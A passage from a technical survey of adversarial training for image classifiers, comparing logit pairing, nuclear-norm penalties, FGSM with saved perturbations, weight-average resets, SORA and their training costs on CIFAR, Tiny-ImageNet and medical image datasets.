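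On Tiny ImageNet, the released model looks best under the weak attack but is the worst of the five under the strong attack. Pairing improves mixed training by three to four points, but the gain disappears when all the training images are adversarial, as it did on CIFAR-10, where pairing changed the accuracy of adversarial-only training from 6.7% to 6.4%. Pairing may therefore mostly offset the effect of including clean images in the mixture. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether the remaining gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface that even their strong attack could not fully search.

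### How matching outputs can mask gradients

The penalty measures the logit difference only at the perturbation the attack found. Training can reduce it by making the network robust to every perturbation within the budget, or by creating a local dip in the loss at that point. Many such dips mask the gradients, so a low penalty can result from gradient masking as well as from robustness.

The penalty also falls when the logits shrink. Halving every logit divides the squared difference by four without changing the network's predictions. Summers and Dinneen found that logit pairing reduced the variance of the logits on clean CIFAR-10 images from 8.31 to 4.02. Replacing pairing with a direct penalty on the size of the logits recovered slightly more than half of pairing's improvement under a ten-step attack.

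Shrinking the logits gives little protection by itself. Mosbach and colleagues tested "logit squeezing", which penalises large logits and uses no adversarial examples. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.0% under the weak attack to 1.7% under the strong one. However, Summers and Dinneen found that adversarial logit pairing improved robustness on small datasets, even under attacks of up to 1,000 steps, so its failure on ImageNet does not show that it would fail on CIFAR-10.

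Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, remove the incentive to shrink the logits by dividing each list of logits by its length before comparing them:

(1 − p) · ‖ z(x)/‖z(x)‖ − z(x + δ)/‖z(x + δ)‖ ‖²

Here p is the network's probability for the clean image, presumably for the correct class, so images that the network is unsure about count for more. Suppose the logits are (4, 2, 0) for the clean image and (2, 1, 0) for the adversarial example. The ordinary squared difference is 5, but the relative one is zero because the two logit vectors have the same direction. Yet the attack has lowered the probability of the first class from 0.87 to 0.67. The term does not penalise this loss of confidence, but the classification loss on the adversarial example does.

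Liu and colleagues combine the relative term with PGD-10 and a form of weight averaging. After each epoch, they blend the new weights with the earlier blended ones and continue training from the result. Their main comparisons mix the effects of the term and the averaging, but the two can be separated in their results for a WideResNet-32-10. With the same averaging throughout, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 48.35% with no pairing, 52.35% with ordinary logit pairing and 53.83% with the relative term. On CIFAR-100, ordinary pairing lowered accuracy from 29.47% to 28.94%, while the relative term raised it to 30.07%. Comparing directions seems to work better than comparing sizes, as with GradAlign, but TRADES with the same averaging reached 53.73% on CIFAR-10, only 0.1 points below the relative term.

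### A penalty on the whole batch

The methods so far compare each image with its own adversarial example separately. NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training) uses all the differences in a batch together. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, stack the logit differences as the rows of a matrix D, with one column per class, and minimise

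ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ‖D‖\*

with the first term summed over the clean images in the batch. The nuclear norm ‖D‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The total squared logit difference is the sum of the squares of the same singular values.

Suppose a batch has two images and two classes. If the rows of D are (3, 0) and (4, 0), the singular values are 5 and 0, and the nuclear norm is 5. If the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the singular values are 3 and 4, and the norm is 7. The total squared difference is 25 in both cases, so the nuclear norm penalises differences less when they all point the same way. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that this smooths the network only where necessary, whereas their earlier method, GAT, restricts all the outputs equally by penalising the squared difference between probabilities.

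Sriramanan and colleagues also prove that the nuclear norm is at least the square root of the total squared difference. A small nuclear norm therefore guarantees small logit differences, and the directional-derivative argument still applies.

NuAT makes its adversarial examples with one step from a random start. In every other batch, this step is also chosen to increase the nuclear norm. On an undefended network, using the nuclear norm spread the wrong predictions over more classes than an attack based on the squared difference did.

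The adversarial examples appear only in the penalty, not in the classification loss. Engstrom and colleagues criticised adversarial logit pairing for using clean images in the classification loss, because this departs from the min-max objective. NuAT departs from it in the same way but reaches about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so this choice does not rule out real robustness.

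The coefficient λ does not transfer well between datasets. The usual value is 4, but Teymourian and colleagues found that training with this value collapses on datasets with more classes, so they used 1. De Jorge and colleagues found that NuAT also needs N-FGSM's noise to avoid collapse at larger budgets.

### Comparing with the attack's starting point

A single-step attack with a random start runs the network at the starting point, x + δ₀, to compute its gradient. If the penalty uses that output in place of the clean one, it saves a forward run. FGSM-PGI, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, does this with a start that is not random. Its objective is

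ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) + λ‖f(x + δ; θ) − f(x + δ₀; θ)‖²

where f is the network's output, δ₀ is a perturbation saved from earlier in training and δ is the result of one FGSM step from there.

The idea of starting FGSM from saved perturbations came from tracking how often the training attack succeeded. The success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and at epoch 74 with FGSM from a random start. It did not drop with PGD-2, which amounts to FGSM started from another FGSM perturbation. Saved perturbations provide a similar start without the extra gradient computation.

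Jia and colleagues tried perturbations from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, and from a running sum of the image's past gradient signs. None of the three collapsed on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies under AutoAttack at the end of training were 47.17%, 46.83% and 49.00%, respectively. Saving perturbations uses memory instead of computation. One set takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 at four bytes per number, and the running-sum version needs two sets.

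To first order, this penalty is also a squared directional derivative, but it is taken at the attack's starting point, in the direction of the attack's step. It can therefore miss a change in the logits between the clean image and the starting point. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 for the clean image but 1 at both the start and the end of the attack, and the other logits do not change. Comparing the end with the start gives a penalty of zero, while comparing it with the clean image gives 16.

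### Pan's three forward runs

Pan combines the per-image comparison of FGSM-PGI with the nuclear norm of NuAT but uses the clean image for both. With z_c and z_a for the clean and adversarial logits of one image, Z_c and Z_a for those of the whole batch, and B for the number of images in it, the objective is

ℓ(x, y; θ) + (γ/B) · ‖Z_c − Z_a‖\* + m · ‖z_c − z_a‖²

The loss ℓ uses smoothed labels, which give the wrong classes a small share of the probability. The coefficients γ and m grow during training, reaching 4.0 and 2.5 on CIFAR-10. Minimising the nuclear norm favours differences that concentrate in a few directions, as the two-image example shows, although Pan describes the norm as penalising them.

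Each training step runs the network forward three times, at x + δ₀ to compute the attack, at x + δ to get the adversarial logits, and at x to get the clean logits. Training takes 1.05 hours, about half the 2 hours of PGD training but more than the 0.7 to 0.8 hours of the strongest two-pass methods. Pass counts alone would suggest a larger saving over PGD training, which needs 11 passes per step with a ten-step attack.

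Pan tried several ways to avoid the clean run. He attributes their failure to a feedback loop created by comparing with x + δ₀. The attack moves every pixel according to the sign of the gradient at x + δ₀, and the penalty then flattens the network at the same point and in the same direction. This weakens the next attack. The outputs at its start and end are now more similar, so the penalty falls without the network becoming more robust. The clean image does not depend on the attack, and the classification loss ties its logits to the correct label.

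The mechanism is plausible, but Pan's results support it less strongly than he claims. He writes that comparing with the starting point destroys robustness, yet the run that used this comparison reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 50.19% for the three-pass method with the same random seed. FGSM-PGI also compares with its starting point and remains robust, perhaps because the classification loss on its adversarial examples penalises a drop in the correct logit that the comparison misses.

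The three two-pass runs with large coefficients failed most clearly, ending between 5% and 8% even with the protection described below. Another version, which compared the adversarial output with that of an averaged copy of the network, collapsed within a few epochs. The clean run thus seems to matter mainly because it allows a stronger penalty. With a moderate penalty, it gained about a third of a point on the one seed that Pan compared.

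On CIFAR-100, a nuclear-norm coefficient of 4.0 reduced accuracy to 11.20%, a problem NuAT also has. Pan found new coefficients with a small search and reached 27.15%, slightly above the 26.90% of PGD training with weight averaging.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Including the clean image does not prevent every collapse. Without further protection, two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs ended with accuracy below 8% under AutoAttack and above 92% on clean images. The other two averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack. Gradient descent does almost nothing to reverse a collapse, so Pan's remedy acts on the weights directly.

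Training already keeps a running average of the weights, like Zhang and colleagues' teacher but with η = 0.9995. When Pan tracked plain FGSM training through a collapse, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while the averaged weights' accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. He argues that random drift cancels out in an average. This is true if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, but not if they follow a random walk, because the average then drifts too. A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind the current weights, since the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of it.

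Pan therefore measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its previous best, he replaces the weights with their average and continues training. He allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The check adds no computation because his setup already uses the same measurement to select the final network.

The usable range for the threshold is narrow. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first epoch of every collapse it dropped by at least 9.6. On one seed, the run reached 50.61% with a threshold of 8. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

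None of the four guarded runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's random search and its search for the smallest successful change are the parts most likely to expose gradient masking, and they succeeded on almost no images where the PGD-based attacks had failed. This is better evidence of real robustness than Kannan and colleagues had for logit pairing.

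The evidence for the reset itself is much weaker, because only one of the four runs triggered it. The other three did not collapse even without it, including one whose seed had collapsed in an unguarded run. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse, because it alters the sequence of random numbers. A control experiment does support the reset. Forcing one at epoch 18, without any check, also rescued the seed that had needed it, at 49.99%.

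Plain FGSM training reached only 38.34% with the guard, because the average deteriorates along with the weights. In one collapsed run of Pan's own method, accuracy on the test images fell while the score on the held-out images stayed high, so a check based on held-out images cannot detect this kind of collapse.

Pan warns that four runs are few. With no collapses in four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, since at that rate all four runs would avoid collapse about 5% of the time. The comparison with the unguarded runs is also inconclusive. If the guard had no effect and two of the eight runs were going to collapse anyway, both would be in the unguarded group about 21% of the time.

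## How the cost of a second adversarial example grows with attack length

Adversarial training with an N-step attack takes N + 1 passes per batch. Adding a second adversarial example for each image doubles this to 2(N + 1), while GradAlign adds a large amount of computation that does not depend on N. The second example should therefore take less computation than GradAlign when the attack is short and more when it is long.

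### Where the two costs cross

According to the published timings, FGSM training with GradAlign takes six to eight passes, including four to six for the penalty. The table adds the same four to six passes to longer attacks and includes two other regularisers for comparison.

| Training method | Extra passes | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarial example | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
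| With the clean image | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| With ELLE | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| With GradAlign | 4 to 6 | 6–8 | 7–9 | 8–10 | 10–12 | 15–17 |
| With a second attacked copy | N + 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 22 |

A second adversarial example takes N + 1 passes when the attack has N steps, so it matches GradAlign's four to six passes at three to five attack steps.

These totals are calculated from published FGSM timings, and most have not been measured directly. They assume that FGSM training in those timings took exactly two passes, and that GradAlign's share stays the same as the attack gets longer. They also assume that both copies get an attack of the same length, that every attack step takes a full pass, and that running computations in parallel saves no time.

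Counting operations avoids the assumption about full passes. For a network with L layers, an attack step takes about 2L operations and a weight update takes 3L, so training on two attacked copies with N attack steps each takes (4N + 6)L. GradAlign takes (2N + 13)L if the attack starts at the clean image, because the first attack step can reuse one of the penalty's gradients. The two counts are equal at N = 3.5, which is within the same range.

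Few people would have to choose between the two methods near that point. GradAlign is useful mainly with attacks of one or two steps, where the second copy takes fewer passes. With PGD-10, the second copy is meant to reduce robust overfitting instead, and the main alternatives are methods that use the clean image.

Niu and colleagues report no results for LogitAlign with PGD, so its performance with longer attacks is unknown. Their PGD-2 experiments at 16/255 cover only GradAlign, which reached 21.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and NoiseAug, which scored about one percentage point higher. LogitAlign would take six passes with PGD-2, twice as many as NoiseAug, so it would have to be clearly more robust to be worth using.

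### Measured times in the FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao provide the most useful measured times. For their FastAT Benchmark, they rewrote more than twenty methods in one code base. They trained each for 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using the same networks, optimiser and batch size and no extra data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, and training times converted to hours.

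| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours, CIFAR-10 | Hours, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 0.55 | 2.25 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 0.54 | 2.27 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 0.72 | 3.18 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 0.82 | 4.25 |
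| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 0.82 | 5.35 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 1.56 | 9.98 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 1.95 | 7.94 |

Neither the published comparison nor the project's website includes LogitAlign or Tack and colleagues' method with two attacked copies, so there are no results for a second adversarial example under the same conditions as the other methods. Doubling the time for FGSM gives a rough estimate for LogitAlign of 1.1 hours on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, well below GradAlign's times. Two PGD copies would take about 3.9 and 15.9 hours. These estimates are probably too high, because the two copies can share a batch.

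GradAlign did worst on Tiny-ImageNet, where it took 4.4 times as long as N-FGSM and was 0.9 points less robust. It also took longer there than PGD training, whose computation it is meant to avoid. On CIFAR-100 it was half a point more robust than N-FGSM but took 2.7 times as long.

ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 was low, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. With three runs, this is consistent with two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. ELLE's accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.19%, with a standard deviation of only 8.82 points, so the failed network probably scored over 35% under PGD. This looks like gradient masking, which AutoAttack detected and PGD mostly missed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported no such collapse at this budget, but they trained for 30 epochs, and the two implementations may also have used different coefficients.

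LIET is a single-step method that removes label information when it creates adversarial examples. It matched PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time. But Pan and Yao helped design it and also chose the settings for its competitors. NuAT's sharp drop on the two harder datasets is consistent with its known sensitivity to the penalty coefficient, so the drop may be due more to tuning than to the method.

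Weight averaging improved PGD training while adding far less computation than a second copy would. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.04% to 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet, and increased training time by at most about 1%. Clean accuracy fell by about three points on both datasets. A method that attacks two copies should therefore be compared with PGD training that already averages its weights.

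### How many steps did PGD training use?

In Pan and Yao's experiments, PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They do not state how many PGD steps they used in training. With ten steps, it should have taken 5.5 times as long if each step takes a full forward and backward pass, or 4.6 times if the code skips the unused weight gradients. The measured ratio corresponds to about six or seven steps, respectively.

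PGD-10 could also fit the measured times if every run included a large fixed overhead. On CIFAR-10, this overhead would have to account for about 890 of the 1,996 seconds that FGSM training took. Part of it comes from the PGD-10 check on 1,000 held-out images that, according to Pan, every method runs after each epoch. Each check takes about as much computation as a fifth of a pass over the training set, which adds up to some 120 seconds over the whole run. Loading and augmenting the images would add more, but it is unclear whether the total could reach 890 seconds.

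The number of PGD steps affects how GradAlign compares with PGD. If the benchmark used PGD-7, PGD-10 would take up to 10.9 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly longer than GradAlign. The comparison with N-FGSM does not depend on the number of steps.

### Sharing a batch

Two copies can go through each attack step together in one larger batch, and ELLE's training times give a rough idea of how much time this might save. In Pan and Yao's measurements, ELLE's three extra passes made training 47% longer than with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 138% longer on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels and probably leave less of the GPU idle. An extra pass therefore took about 0.3 times as long as an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 times on Tiny-ImageNet.

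If a second attacked copy had the same advantage, the break-even point would move to longer attacks. Let r be the time that an extra pass takes in a shared batch, relative to an ordinary pass, and G the number of ordinary passes that would take as long as GradAlign's penalty. The two methods then take equally long when

r(N + 1) = G

In the benchmark, G is 3.6 on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. A second adversarial example would be faster for attacks of up to ten steps on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny-ImageNet. These limits are very approximate, because r comes from a different method and any fixed overhead distorts both numbers. If the benchmark's code does not already compute GradAlign's two gradients in a shared batch, doing so would lower the limits further.

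### Memory for two copies

Doubling the batch doubles the memory for the layer outputs that backpropagation needs, but the weights take no more space. NuAT and GAT, which both train on a clean image and its adversarial example together, used about 6.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.56 for FGSM, and 1.90 gigabytes on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.39. Using two copies thus raised peak memory by about 40% in these experiments, though the increase would be closer to 100% with a larger batch.

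GradAlign used slightly more memory than these methods, at 2.01 gigabytes on CIFAR-10 and 6.76 on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE used the most of the three regularisation approaches, at 2.50 and 8.85 gigabytes. Longer attacks need no additional memory, because the program can discard the results of each step before starting the next. For example, PGD with weight averaging used the same amount of memory as FGSM on both datasets.

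If two copies do not fit in memory, a program can still train on their divergence by processing them separately. Let D(p₁, p₂) be the divergence between the network's predictions for the two adversarial examples. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the weights is the sum of two parts, one through p₁ with p₂ held fixed and the other through p₂ with p₁ held fixed. The program can therefore

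- run the first example forward and keep only p₁,
- run the second example forward and backward with p₁ fixed, and keep p₂,
- run the first example forward again, then backward with p₂ fixed.

Processing the two copies separately takes one additional forward run, or a third of a pass, which is negligible compared with the 22 passes for two PGD-10 copies. It also loses the time saved by sharing a batch. Networks that normalise each layer using batch statistics will behave slightly differently, because each copy gets its own statistics.

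### Fewer epochs

Training for fewer epochs reduces the computation any method needs by the same proportion. Wong and colleagues combined random-start FGSM with standard techniques for fast training and reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in six minutes, and 43% on ImageNet at 2/255 in 12 hours. Two of these techniques, according to Niu and colleagues, are a learning rate that rises and then falls during a short run and half-precision arithmetic.

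Training for 30 epochs with two PGD-10 copies would take 660 passes over the training set, less than a third of the 2,200 that one copy takes over 200 epochs. However, robust overfitting develops late in training, so such a short schedule would also remove much of the reason for adding the second copy. Even the halved schedule that Tack and colleagues tested had 100 epochs.

### A weaker second attack

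The two copies can use attacks of different lengths. If the first attack has N steps and the second has K, training takes N + K + 2 passes. Pairing a PGD-10 example with an FGSM example would take 13 passes, and pairing it with a PGD-2 example would take 14. The second copy would add two or three passes, fewer than GradAlign adds.

The closest published evidence is mixed. The augmentation method described earlier attacks both of its copies for only two steps, which shows that training on two copies does not require long attacks. But when Tack and colleagues trained a network by comparing an attacked copy with a clean one, the K = 0 case, it became less robust. An FGSM partner lies between these cases, and its effect probably depends on how much of PGD-10's increase in the loss a single step can achieve.

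That share should be fairly large as long as the loss stays nearly linear. Training on a PGD-10 example in every batch also makes a collapse less likely, because the network cannot reduce its loss by resisting FGSM alone. A direct test would vary K while keeping the first attack, the augmentations and the divergence coefficient fixed.

### Reusing gradients and perturbations

Free adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, reuses gradients most directly. It runs each batch through the network several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the network's weights and the perturbation. The next run starts from the new perturbation, which was therefore computed with slightly older weights.

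Niu and colleagues point out that the name "free" adversarial training is misleading, because repeating each batch often requires many more training steps. In their results for a WideResNet-28-10, training with eight repetitions took about as long as FGSM training but reached only 41.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about six points less than NoiseAug. In the FastAT Benchmark, it took about as long as N-FGSM and was less robust on all three datasets. The same approach could in principle update perturbations for two copies in two passes, but these results give little reason to expect it to beat adding noise.

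Saving perturbations between epochs works better. FGSM-PGI does this, and it came within 0.6 points of PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in 38% of the training time. Its main drawback is memory use. Pan and Yao also helped develop FGSM-UAP, which starts instead from universal perturbations, meant to work on many images at once. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-UAP used 4.58 gigabytes, a quarter of what FGSM-PGI needed, and reached 18.90% accuracy, against 19.55% for FGSM-PGI.

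A saved perturbation is harder to reuse for a second augmented copy because the program would have to crop, flip or rotate the perturbation in the same way as the image, and a colour change could still make it less effective. LogitAlign instead adds noise, which leaves every pixel in place, so the perturbation for the clean image could serve as a starting point for the attack on the noisy copy.

### What SORA reuses

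SORA reuses only a single number from earlier batches, which sets the size of the next attack step. Every single-step attack computes the input gradient g at its starting point. The backward run for the weight update then starts from the loss on the adversarial example, and continuing it as far as the pixels gives a second input gradient, g′, for almost no extra computation. Let s = sign(g) be the direction of the attack. Teymourian and colleagues calculate

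v = (s · g′) / ‖g‖₁

The ratio v is the slope of the loss along s at the end of the attack divided by the slope at the start. If v = 1, the two slopes are equal. If v is negative, the attack has gone past a peak and the loss is falling.

For a quadratic loss, the slope changes at a constant rate along the step. If a step of size α reduces the slope to v times its original value, it reaches zero at α/(1 − v), where the loss is highest. SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant to keep the estimate stable:

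α\* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)), or 2ε if v is 1 or more

In the two-pixel image, g = (0.01, −0.03), so ‖g‖₁ = 0.04. If g′ = (0.005, −0.015), then v = 0.5 and α\* = 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels. If g′ = (−0.005, 0.015), then v = −0.5 and α\* falls to 0.013, or about 3 levels. At a budget of 8/255, the step reaches its maximum of 16 levels once v exceeds about 0.68.

The next batch contains different images, so SORA relies on curvature being similar across the training set. It uses a running average of v that gives each new batch a weight of 5%, so a batch's influence halves after about 14 batches. It also draws a separate step size for each pixel between zero and α\*. Training still takes two passes, because SORA neither attacks a second copy nor differentiates through a gradient.

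The table gives Teymourian and colleagues' results for two sets of medical images at 8/255, with a PreAct-ResNet-18. Accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Method | Passes | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 6 to 8 | 0.77% | 15.51% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| ELLE | 5 | 34.60% | 42.67% |
| SORA | 2 | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 50.70% | 48.56% |

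SORA is the only two-pass method in the table that works on both datasets. On PathMNIST, however, a second attack step improves on SORA by 5.3 points with one more pass, and PGD-10 adds another 9.9 points. On TissueMNIST, ten steps are hardly better than one step with noise. GradAlign fails on PathMNIST despite using much more computation, but a different coefficient might have helped.

The value of a longer attack varies greatly between datasets. Going from PGD-2 to PGD-10 takes eight more passes, while attacking a second copy with PGD-2 takes three. On PathMNIST, the second copy would have to recover much of a ten-point gap to be the better use of computation, but on TissueMNIST the gap is only 1.8 points.
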